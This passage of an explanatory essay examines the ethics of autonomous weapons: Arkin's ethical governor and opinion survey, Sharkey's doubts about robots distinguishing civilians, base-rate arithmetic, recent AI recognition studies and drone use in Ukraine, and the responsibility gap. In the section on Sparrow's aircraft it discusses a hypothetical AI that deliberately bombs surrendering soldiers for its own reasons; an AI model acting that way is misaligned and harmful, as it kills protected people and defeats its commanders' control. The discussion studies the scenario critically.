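Arkin later returned to the problem of measurement with Wagner and other colleagues from Penn State and Lockheed Martin, and with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* reuses the convoy and taxi scenario to illustrate their scoring system. A weapon scores 0 if its proposed use is illegal, 1 if it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and more if it improves on that minimum. Scoring against the legal minimum avoids the need for data on soldiers, but it also means a high score cannot show that a robot meets Arkin's original standard.

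### What roboticists, soldiers and the public thought

The Army project also included an online opinion survey, which closed in October 2007. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin 2007) reports 430 usable responses, more than half of them from roboticists. Moshkina and Arkin advertised the survey through robotics newsletters, magazines and online groups, so the respondents were self-selected. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied. They warned that the sample did not represent the wider population.

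One set of questions asked whether it was acceptable to take human life in open warfare and covert operations, "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". The table gives the average share of each group who agreed. Some people belong to more than one group.

| Group | Respondents | Killing by a soldier | Killing by a robot under a soldier's control | Killing by an autonomous robot | Want higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers |
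|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 234 | 65% | 54% | 31% | 67% |
| Military experience | 127 | 79% | 70% | 44% | 58% |
| Policymaking experience | 69 | 81% | 71% | 45% | 62% |
| General public | 116 | 64% | 49% | 25% | 70% |
| All | 430 | 68% | 56% | 33% | 66% |

Every group found autonomous robots the least acceptable. The low figure for roboticists is striking because, in a companion paper on this group alone, Moshkina and Arkin reported that 93 per cent had a positive attitude towards robots. Acceptance also depended on the task. Across the whole sample, 85 per cent accepted autonomous robots for reconnaissance, but only 30 per cent for crowd control.

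More survey respondents saw the risk to civilian lives as a significant concern (67 per cent) than saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit (53 per cent). Fifty-nine per cent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, though only 49 per cent of policymakers did. When asked who would be responsible for an autonomous robot's lethal mistakes, 77 per cent placed significant blame on senior military authorities, 71 per cent on the designer and 41 per cent on the robot itself.

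The 66 per cent who wanted higher standards for robots would presumably reject a robot only as good as a soldier. The gap between 68 per cent and 33 per cent is harder for Arkin to explain, because the question stipulated that the killing would be lawful. Some respondents may not have believed that a robot could obey the law. The others must have objected to something besides lawbreaking, so making robots more law-abiding would not address their objection.

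### From better conduct to a reason to build

Arkin compares existing soldiers with possible future robots. His evidence about soldiers comes from a long and frustrating war, whereas most of his claims about robots concern what designers could give them or leave out. A fair test would compare real robots with real soldiers in the same kind of mission. If the comparison assumes future sensors and better software for robots, it should assume them for soldiers too. A remotely operated weapon could even use Arkin's governor, with a person choosing the target and the software able to block the shot. Arkin and colleagues came close to this idea when they proposed that, when an operator is in direct control, their system should warn that person of any violations.

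Arkin replies that he was stating a research hypothesis, not reporting a result. In the 2010 article he wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the work would succeed and listed target identification among the "daunting problems remaining". This answers the charge that he exaggerated what he had built, but his stated conviction that robots can do better than soldiers still lacks direct evidence.

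In a 2012 reply, "The Case Against Robotic Warfare", the philosopher Ryan Tonkens objected to Arkin's conclusion. He sympathised with Arkin's aim and agreed that any military robots should behave ethically, but did not think this was enough to justify developing them. Even if robots committed fewer crimes than soldiers, there might be better ways to prevent those crimes, and the robots might do other kinds of harm.

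The Surgeon General's survey suggests some of these other ways. In the findings Arkin lists, roughly one Marine in three and more than one soldier in four did not think their officers and sergeants had clearly forbidden the mistreatment of non-combatants. About three in ten had faced ethical situations they did not know how to handle, despite their training. Clearer orders and better training would address both problems without a new weapon. Arkin thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. He may be right about some of them, but the conduct of troops who were not given clear instructions is poor evidence that instruction cannot work.

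Arkin did not want armies to deploy such robots based on his hypothesis alone. In his later paper on the plight of the non-combatant, he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet the required standard. He preferred this to an immediate ban, which would also rule out robots that might save civilian lives, but he was willing to consider a ban if the research failed. He was therefore closer to his critics on deployment than on research. But ending a moratorium once robots outperform soldiers would require a reliable measure of how often soldiers unlawfully kill civilians, which the survey in Iraq did not provide.

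## Whether a robot could tell a combatant from a civilian

Arkin's ethical governor depends on accurate facts about a target. In articles from 2007 to 2012, Noel Sharkey argued that no robot could supply the most important fact, whether the person in front of it is a combatant or a civilian. Some of his reasons concerned limits of the cameras and software of the time, which later engineering could in principle overcome. Others concerned the law or the way insurgents fight, and would apply even to a robot with perfect sensors.

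### Sensors, definitions and intentions

A robot of that period might carry cameras, infrared and temperature sensors, sonar and lasers. Sharkey wrote in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that these could perhaps tell it that something was human, but little else. Some laboratory systems could recognise faces or expressions, but not on people moving in real time. British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. In 2012 Sharkey added that robots could not recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the laws of war also protect.

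Sharkey thought better sensors would not be enough, because a programmer must also specify what the robot is looking for. The instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is useless without a definition of "civilian" that a program can apply. By his account, the law does not provide one. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who does not belong to certain categories of combatant. Under the protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

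A programmer could work with a negative definition of civilians by describing combatants and having the robot treat everyone else as a civilian. This works well enough if combatants wear uniforms, but fails when they dress like civilians, because a camera cannot detect membership of an armed group.

Sharkey also argued that telling an insurgent from a bystander requires a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people intend and what they will probably do next. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The children are the better example, because a robot could correctly detect a rifle and still be wrong about the threat, although a frightened soldier might make the same mistake. The insurgents at the burial may well be lawful targets, and a simple rule against attacking cemeteries, like the one in Arkin's prototype, would protect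 them without requiring the robot to judge their intentions.

Sharkey conceded that if all fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, or better still radio tags, robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombing. But he believed the whole point of these weapons was to fight insurgents. John Canning, the US Navy engineer, wanted armed robots but agreed with Sharkey that insurgents would be hard to identify. Canning and Dabringer (2010) wrote in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* that insurgents and civilians look alike, and that what is hard for human troops "won't be any easier for a machine".

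### What a small error rate does in a crowd

Even a fairly accurate robot could kill mostly civilians. Suppose, for illustration, that a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and that a robot correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. It would flag 19 of the 20 fighters, but it would also flag 49 of the 980 civilians. Of the 68 people flagged, 72 per cent would be civilians.

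If *p* is the share of fighters in the population and *a* is the share of each group identified correctly, the share of civilians among those flagged as fighters is (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) + *ap*]. The table shows how this share varies with *p* and *a*, with counts of people rounded to whole numbers.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Accuracy on each group | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
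|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 20 | 99% | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 | 5% |

A classifier that would be disastrous in a town with few fighters does far better where half the people are fighters. It is therefore hard to judge from an accuracy figure whether a weapon is fit for use without also knowing how many civilians will be around it.

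The arithmetic applies to soldiers too, if they classify people at a glance and shoot. But soldiers can usually watch for longer, shout a warning or ask someone, and a robot could do some of this as well. Designers could also set a stricter threshold, so that the robot misses more fighters but mistakes fewer civilians for fighters. The protocol's rule about doubt seems to require this, despite some military disadvantage.

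### Why proportionality is a separate problem

Even a robot that identified everyone correctly would have to determine whether the civilian deaths it expected were excessive relative to the military gain. Sharkey divided this into an easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon so that it does less damage, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, 200 children are near the target, and the software finds a munition that kills only fifty of them.

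There is no common unit for comparing the death of an insurgent commander with the deaths of children, and the legal term "excessive" does not specify a method that a programmer could implement. Sharkey wrote that the military advantage is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without the attack and on whether the target is really there. In 2002, according to the journalist Seymour Hersh, CIA operators of a Predator mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, whom later reports described as local men gathering scrap metal. Informants can also lie. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to erase gambling debts or settle family quarrels.

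These cases show that bad information ruins a proportionality judgement, but humans made both mistakes. Sharkey accepted that commanders also lack a metric and must rely on subjective estimates, so the lack of one doesn't show that a human would judge more accurately than a program. Engineers can always supply numbers, as Arkin's team did when it scored targets from 1 to 5, and a program might learn to imitate experienced commanders' decisions.

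Sharkey's stronger point is that a responsible person should make this decision because it is a value judgement about other people's lives. This is a moral claim, so no advance in computing would refute it.

### Machines that attack only weapons

Canning hoped to avoid much of the problem by changing what robots would target on their own. In his 2006 briefing, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he complained that the military had to keep a human operator for every armed machine to prevent accidental killings, which made large numbers of them too expensive. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A robot would find and destroy enemy weapons by itself, and commanders would switch it to remote control when they wanted to attack people.

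Canning proposed that a robot may target weapons but not the people using them, or, in his image, the bow or the arrow but not the archer. He pointed to weapons that already worked this way, including the Phalanx and CAPTOR, a sea mine that ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo at submarines. Anti-tank mines had also aroused much less opposition than anti-personnel mines. Canning and Dabringer reported that Navy lawyers would require a human in the loop for robots designed to target people, but might allow autonomy for those designed to target only weapons.

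Targeting weapons instead of people works best for large weapons that few civilians own, such as submarines. It works much less well for a rifle in someone's hands. *Robot Rules of War* (2007) explained that, under this theory, a robot could destroy an insurgent's AK-47, and if the insurgent died too, his death would be collateral damage. This relabelling is unnecessary for a real fighter. Canning's own briefing quotes a military lawyer who saw no legal difference between targeting the gun and targeting the person holding it. The relabelling is worse for a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his animals, because it makes a mistaken killing look like a side effect.

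Sharkey doubted that a robot could attack weapons while sparing people, because it usually could not hit a weapon without hitting its owner and might not recognize a weapon. He imagined a little girl being "blown away" because she pointed her ice cream at a robot to offer it some. An enemy could also put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital to trick the robot into attacking. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives onto enemy radars, has a similar weakness, since it cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on a school.

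Canning had foreseen such tricks. He wanted the robot's sensor data recorded, as police cars film traffic stops, to provide evidence of the enemy's guilt. This might help a government defend itself afterwards, but it would not protect the people in the school. Lin and colleagues concluded that, if Sharkey was right about the technology, the proposal "merely postpones the discrimination problem". They still thought it worth pursuing as an extra layer of protection, which seems right as long as nobody uses it as a reason to drop the others.

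### Using less than lethal force

Before shooting at an enemy's rifle, Canning's robot would warn him through a loudspeaker, and then perhaps use a device such as Active Denial, a beam that painfully heats the skin, to make him drop the weapon. Canning's "dream machine" would walk up to an enemy soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half with a diamond-tipped blade, hand back the pieces and wish him a nice day. Against a tank or ship, Canning and Dabringer suggested disabling the engine or steering, or making a hole in the gun barrel, which might spare the crew.

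This workaround does the most to reduce the harm from a mistake, because the girl with the ice cream might be hurt and terrified but would probably live.

However, Canning's plan was non-lethal only for people who cooperated. An enemy who kept using his weapon would die. It therefore depended on people understanding the warning and being able to obey it. A deaf civilian might fail to respond, and so might a wounded soldier lying on top of his gun. Armies would also hesitate to send a machine to saw up rifles while the enemy's comrades were shooting at their own troops.

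### Kill boxes and sentry zones

Another way round the problem is to use the robot only where nearly everyone is an enemy. A kill box is an area of heavy fighting where commanders loosen the rules of engagement because they presume that civilians have fled. Lin and colleagues thought that armies might use robots there first, and could test and improve them there. In terms of the table above, using the robot in a kill box raises the share of fighters without changing the classifier.

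The presumption that everyone left in a kill box is a combatant may be false, because civilians who are old, ill or trapped often stay behind. If the robot attacks everyone it detects, its accuracy does not protect them. Even a kill box with no civilians may still contain soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

The robot must also stay inside its assigned area. Sharkey compared future robots with the BLU-108, a munition that parachutes towards the ground and releases four warheads that detect hot objects such as vehicles. It cannot tell an army truck from a bus, so a human must choose a place where there are no buses. The BLU-108 covers only about 820 feet in every direction, but a mobile robot can go as far as its fuel or battery allows. Sharkey was particularly worried by an Air Force request for munitions that could "reacquire" a lost target. If a targeted truck overtook a school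 bus, the weapon might reacquire the bus instead. Engineers could program a boundary that the robot may not cross, but this would not protect a bus inside it.

Sentry zones rely on warning people to keep out. Lin and colleagues would allow armed robots to guard a perimeter if there were also safeguards against accidents, such as a child wandering in. They compared the remaining risk to that of guard dogs. This comparison understates the danger, because a burst of machine-gun fire is much more likely to kill someone than a dog bite is.

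The automatic sentry guns on the Korean border are the obvious example. Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* remarked that discrimination was "hardly their forte". This is less dangerous on a closed strip of land than it would be in a city. But if everyone who crosses is presumed hostile, the guns would kill a North Korean soldier who was walking across to defect, not to attack.

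### The reply that soldiers also make mistakes

Lin and colleagues asked why critics should hold robots to a standard that soldiers do not meet. In their example, a robot enters a building where terrorists are known to hide, and a girl chasing a ball runs towards it. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her. Lin and colleagues suggested that a robot would be less likely to, since it does not overreact out of fear. But staying calm does not help if the robot has classified the girl as an attacker. The example shows the advantage of having time to look again, but the robot must still be able to recognize that she is a child.

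They also expected robots to eventually do better than remote operators. When an operator on another continent pulls the trigger, the scene can change before the weapon fires. A robot near the target would avoid this delay. If it could discriminate as well as the operator, they argued, the ethics of war might even require its use. The argument is good if robots can discriminate that well, but Sharkey objected that they could not.

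Sharkey granted that humans make errors and behave unethically, but argued that they can be held accountable. He said punishing a robot makes as much sense as threatening to break the door off a washing machine that leaves stains. This does not address accuracy, because it does not show that robots would kill more civilians. Sharkey also argued that more civilians could die if accountability no longer enforced the law. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence of how large the effect would be.

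His better answer was that a machine "can go really wrong in a way that no human ever would". Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, but a thousand copies of the same robot will all make the same mistake. An enemy who discovers how to trigger it can do so repeatedly until someone changes the software. Robots and soldiers could therefore have the same average error rate but very different risks of committing a massacre.

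### What has changed in machine recognition

Sharkey's claims about sensors and vision depended on the technology of 2008 and are now out of date. In 2012 he expected "some limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances within the next fifty years, but it took much less time. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), a study of how a decade of AI models described photographs, found that recognition errors had fallen and that recent models seldom left out the important things they had recognised. Software can now often tell that a picture shows a hospital ward, which is much more than detecting that "something is a human".

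Some of the remaining errors are of kinds that matter in war. In one of the study's examples, a recent Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. This resembles the error in Sharkey's ice cream example, although the model was only describing a photograph.

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested something nearer to targeting. In a simulation, three AI models that could interpret images had to defend against hostile drones. Each object that appeared had a 70 per cent chance of being hostile, and a 15 per cent chance each of being a bird or a harmless civilian drone. Across 240 games, the models attacked at most one bird, but they attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more each, because these looked so much like the hostile ones. The same pattern would be worrying with people, since a model that could reliably tell people from animals might still mistake a civilian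 for a fighter in the same clothes.

Distance and movement make recognition harder. *DroneGround* (2026), which describes a system for identifying what a drone is carrying, reports failures when the load is very small, badly blurred or mostly hidden behind the drone's body. At long range, the load may fill only a few pixels. A rifle under a coat would presumably be similarly hard to identify.

Armies are using machine recognition anyway. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that both Russia and Ukraine fly AI-powered drones. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it, now without an operator"), quotes a Ukrainian soldier who says the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and draw a box round it when the operator may not see it. This is good evidence that machines can spot things better than human eyes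 can, but it doesn't show how often they misidentify what they spot.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined this drone and others believe they can prove that AI chose the final targets, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). If so, the drone may have recognised the petrol station correctly, but camera images cannot establish whether the station is a lawful target, because that depends on who uses the fuel.

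### What better recognition leaves open

Sharkey's point about definitions still applies in a different form. Modern systems learn from examples, so programmers do not have to define a civilian. But in supervised learning, the most direct way to train a classifier, someone has to label the examples. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that such weapons can be as precise as promised only if people can sort potential targets into categories. Tanks are easy to label, but if the labeller cannot tell from a video whether a man in ordinary clothes is an insurgent, the software will learn the labeller's guesses.

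The most direct recent reply to Sharkey is the philosopher Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which argues that the law governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb cannot tell a combatant from a civilian, but it is lawful if the person who drops it chooses the target properly. Sharkey had said much the same about the BLU-108. They disagree less about the law than about robots that roam so far that no human has really chosen the target.

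Wood also thinks that the law requires attackers to infer less about people's intentions than Sharkey supposed. Soldiers who surrender must show it clearly, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and software can recognise those gestures. Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise because they may be unable to signal. The law protects those whom an attacker "should" recognise as out of action. Wood says this depends on what the attacker could reasonably know, so a pilot has a lighter duty than an infantryman in the same trench as the wounded soldier. This gives armies an incentive to send robots with poor sensors, because doing so could lighten their duty. The rule that attackers must choose weapons that minimise harm does not remove this incentive, because it covers civilians and not wounded enemies.

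In another of Wood's examples, a commander can attack a headquarters with a bomb that will kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians, or with an armed drone that sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle and will probably kill three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that the commander must choose the drone. The argument is persuasive if these are the only options, but it leaves out a raid by soldiers, who can tell a mop from a rifle.

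When fighters don't wear uniforms, Wood recommends that a robot treat everyone as a civilian until they take a direct part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a weapon at someone. A robot can take the risk of waiting, and this rule removes much of the need to guess at intentions. But some people take part without holding a weapon. They keep watch, carry supplies or direct mortar fire by mobile phone, which from a distance looks the same as making a personal call. When in doubt, Wood would have the robot hold its fire. The robot could then obey the law, but it would be much less useful against the insurgents Sharkey thought armies wanted it to fight.

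## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime

Better recognition software would lead to fewer unlawful killings, but someone would still have to be held responsible for those that remained. If the weapon chose its own target, it may be that no person deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name. Matthias worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany and wrote mostly about civilian machines, mentioning missile targeting systems only in passing. Three years later Sparrow made a similar argument about war, without citing him.

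### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias started from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is. This is fair because responsibility depends on control, and the operator knows from the manual how the machine will behave and can decide what to do with it.

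A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Similarly, a robot pet might learn that galloping saves battery power and then run into a small child.

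Matthias did not think more careful programming would close the gap. A programmer can read and correct the rules in a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and people can check it only by testing how it behaves. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors. Supervision often fails too. Nobody can keep up with a computer that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, and a program that diagnoses lung cancer is useful in remote areas because they have no experienced pathologists, so nobody there can check its diagnoses. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so law and moral practice would have to adapt.

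The cancer program is a weak example of a responsibility gap. Its designers knew that it would make mistakes and deliberately made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. They can answer for that choice even though they cannot predict which patients it will misdiagnose. Matthias dismissed statistics about a machine's errors because they do not guarantee that it will make none. But people are often responsible for risks whose victims they could not have named in advance. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the danger even though he does not know which child he will hit, if any.

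### Sparrow's aircraft

Sparrow told Dabringer that he wrote "Killer Robots" partly to investigate how moral responsibility relates to having a body. In his central example, an uninhabited aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender.

Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The machine acted with full knowledge of the situation, and it had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers, or it was avenging robots that the enemy had destroyed. Some of these reasons are more plausible than they sound, because an army might well program a weapon to preserve its own forces and damage enemy morale. A human pilot who did the same thing would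 immediately face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge when a machine does it.

His argument has four premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody is normally responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. The officer who sends it into battle is not responsible either.
4. The weapon itself is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
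5. Therefore armies may not use such weapons.

Each premise drew replies within a few years. The argument also assumes that nobody else can be blamed. Lin and colleagues listed more candidates, including the procurement officer and the President of the United States.

### Whether somebody must answer for each death

Sparrow regards the first premise as a requirement of *jus in bello*, or perhaps as a precondition for applying its rules at all. An army that kills people without anyone being responsible for the decision treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. The premise also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. Sparrow expected this to have disastrous consequences for how armies fight.

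He accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accidental death in war, but he objects to weapons that make this normal. The premise therefore covers lawful killings as well as crimes. If nobody is responsible when the aircraft chooses to bomb prisoners, the same is true when it chooses to bomb a tank crew.

In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), the computer scientist Thomas Hellström suggested that a society could decide to share responsibility for its war robots, as it does for its roads, instead of holding an individual responsible. Officials who set speed limits know some people will die, but hardly anyone holds them responsible for particular deaths, because people think the benefits of traffic outweigh the harm.

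The comparison is much less convincing for war. Most people who face the risks of traffic also benefit from it, and in a democracy they can vote for lower speed limits. Civilians in a country under attack cannot vote in the attacker's elections and may face the danger of its robots without benefiting from them. Under shared responsibility, their families could still receive compensation, but they would not get the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve.

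### The programmers

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but he describes two situations in which they were not. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepts that risk when it uses it. Or the weapon may have learned from experience to do something its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them in that case to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

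The Navy study's chapter on law contains the most detailed early reply to this premise. Lin and colleagues credit Asaro for his contribution to it, and the approach is recognisably his. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), Asaro argued that legal theory might be the best guide to distributing responsibility in complex systems of people and machines. The law can deal with many cases by treating the robot as a product, like a toaster, without deciding whether it has intentions or moral agency.

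A manufacturer is negligent if it fails to warn its customers of a danger it knows about, or fails to take proper care over a danger it should have foreseen. The second kind of negligence weakens Sparrow's defence of the programmers, because a company that sells a learning weapon can predict that the weapon might learn some bad lessons, even if it cannot predict what they will be. Lin and colleagues admit, however, that deciding which risks of such a robot are foreseeable is a "deep and vexing problem". They also want the robot industry to develop proper standards, because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it did what the rest of its industry does.

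Courts can also divide fault, holding one party 10 per cent responsible for an accident and another 90 per cent. A badly designed recognition program, a poor camera, a weak battery and the owner's instructions might all contribute to the same death. In many places the law makes every party at fault equally liable for compensation, even if not equally to blame. This would help a victim's family, who could hardly be expected to work out whether the camera or the software had failed.

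Product liability works best for the most likely accidents, which involve problems such as bad cameras and hurried testing. It works less well for Sparrow's aircraft, because he stipulates that nothing malfunctioned, and a court has to find some fault before it can divide it up. Liability law is also mainly about compensation. Lin and colleagues contrast a toy robot whose plastic missiles choke several small children, which would lead to a lawsuit, with a robot that somebody builds with a bomb inside to kill people in the street, which would lead to a prosecution. Bombing prisoners is much more like the second case.

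Peter Singer asked soldiers, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch who would be responsible, and they did not know how to answer. In an interview quoted in Brandeis University's *Is It Ethical to Use Robots in War?*, he complained that "the robotics companies are only thinking in terms of product liability". Asaro later described liability as a central ethical issue in regulating robots and artificial intelligence in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*.

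### The commanding officer

The officer who ordered the weapon's use is the obvious person to blame, and Sparrow reports that armed forces preferred this answer. An artillery officer knows that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. Sparrow allows that the same reasoning may apply if autonomy makes a weapon only somewhat unpredictable.

Sparrow thinks autonomy must be more than unpredictability. Otherwise, the army could trust a more autonomous weapon less to hit the right target, whereas people buy smart weapons because they expect them to be more reliable. In his view, these weapons really choose their targets, so the officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. Past some level of autonomy, he thinks, it would be unfair to punish the officer for the weapon's choices.

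This step is doubtful, because a weapon can hit the right target more often than artillery does and still fail in ways that are harder to foresee. Sparrow therefore has not shown that autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. If it does not, the officer who deploys the weapon is in much the same position as an artillery officer.

Lin and colleagues blamed the officer too, since they regarded an obedient robot as his tool. They expected Sparrow to object that a robot might learn to disobey, and replied that learning could not change the part of the program that contains the laws of war. Under this design, Sparrow's aircraft could not conclude that it may kill prisoners, even if it learned that they are a burden to guard.

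This limit on learning is harder to maintain than it sounds. A fixed rule against killing soldiers who surrender works only if the robot can recognize surrender, which it might have to learn. What the robot counts as surrender could then change even if the rule did not.

Lin and colleagues also considered a different reply, that if military parents may raise a child to become a soldier, and the army may accept him as a volunteer as an adult, then training a robot for service should be acceptable too. They noted the objection that a child develops free will and a robot does not. Even without this objection, the analogy would not answer Sparrow, because the adult recruit can be held responsible for his own crimes.

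Elsewhere in the study they were less sure about blaming the commander, and wrote that simply declaring him responsible "may oversimplify matters" if inadequate testing had missed a design fault. They also suggested borrowing from the law of agency, under which an actor is bound by the contracts his agent signs for him. Whoever authorised a robot to act on his behalf would be legally responsible for what it did. They warned that such a law should not protect the makers of badly designed robots.

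Arkin wanted operators to accept responsibility before the mission, through his responsibility advisor. This would make it easy to find someone to charge, but the charge would be unfair if the robot did something the operator could neither foresee nor prevent. Arkin's answer therefore depends on his ethical governor working well enough to make such behaviour rare.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposed that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots did, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Sparrow's wording gives this idea some support, because he asks only that someone "should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". A volunteer would also have less reason to complain of unfairness than an officer who had no choice. But accepting blame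 does not make a person guilty, just as a court would be wrong to let an innocent man serve a murderer's sentence because he offered to.

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argued that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of those below them. On this view, if autonomous weapons operate within the hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors are responsible for what the weapons do. This is a good answer to Sparrow, who considered only a few candidates for blame. A minister who buys a weapon after hardly any testing may deserve more blame for its crimes than the captain who receives it. As with product liability, though, it is less clear who, if anyone, is responsible when everyone in the hierarchy did their job properly.

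Hellström added that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so a general who gives an order is no less responsible because a soldier is also to blame for carrying it out. The 2023 paper *The Soldier's Share* also rejects Sparrow's view and argues that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly.

### Punishing the machine

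Sparrow seriously considered whether the robot itself could be held responsible. To hold someone morally responsible is to think that praise or blame, and so reward or punishment, would be appropriate. An army could do unpleasant things to a robot, such as docking any wages it earned, locking it up, giving electric shocks to its damage sensors or destroying it.

Sparrow thought that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot had friction in its gears or could not log on to play chess. People would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubted that any machine would ever meet this condition. One that did would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Sending it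 to war would then defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by considering what punishment is for. Retribution, reform and deterrence all seem to require a moral agent, who can owe a debt to society, improve his character or recognise himself in another offender. Destroying a dangerous robot would be a way to prevent further attacks, like putting down an animal that has attacked someone. They thought the law might nevertheless come to treat robots as "quasi-agents" with some rights and duties, long before any robot became a person. The law already treats children this way, since they cannot sign contracts but are protected by the laws against murder.

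Comparing robots to quasi-agents such as children is a poor answer to Sparrow, because the law usually shields children from punishment. Corporations are a more promising precedent, since courts do punish them, even though a Lord Chancellor of England supposedly remarked that they have "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Fines work on corporations because they exist to make money. Physically punishing a robot would achieve nothing, and Lin and colleagues could not name a penalty that would work on robots as fines work on companies.

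A later chapter on the same question, *Forms of Robot Liability*, concludes that punishing robots is currently neither coherent nor practical, but that the law could extend corporate criminal responsibility to cover harm by robots. This seems a better use of the corporation, because it makes the corporation itself the defendant. A court might convict a manufacturer even if no single engineer had committed a crime.

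Hellström thought that the more a robot learns, the harder it is to blame its developers, but the more sensible it may become to blame the robot. "Punishing" a robot might make sense if it changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame. He expected people to assign more responsibility to robots as they gained "autonomous power", his term for the amount and level of action, interaction and decision that a robot can manage alone. A landmine is fully autonomous but has very little autonomous power, because it can only explode.

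Hellström had some evidence that people are willing to blame machines. In a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett, 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. Kim and Hinds found in 2006 that people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted with more autonomy, and less when it explained its behaviour. Hellström said that an inclination to blame robots does not justify blaming them, and he shared the worry that people might use robots to escape blame themselves.

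Whether a learning robot can properly be punished depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is only to improve behaviour, retraining the robot may be enough, and Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment meant to reform might not require suffering. But retraining would do nothing for a relative who wants retribution for a death. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reasonably calls Sparrow's argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, because the argument relies so heavily on punishment rather than on other ways of answering for a wrong.

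### Child soldiers and the actual conclusion

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that a machine could be too independent for its commander to answer for it but not independent enough to answer for itself. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. Sparrow writes that when child armies fight, as they had in Angola and Liberia, "no one is in control". But the children do not understand the moral meaning of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. A child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, so the difficulty is not simply that children are unpredictable.

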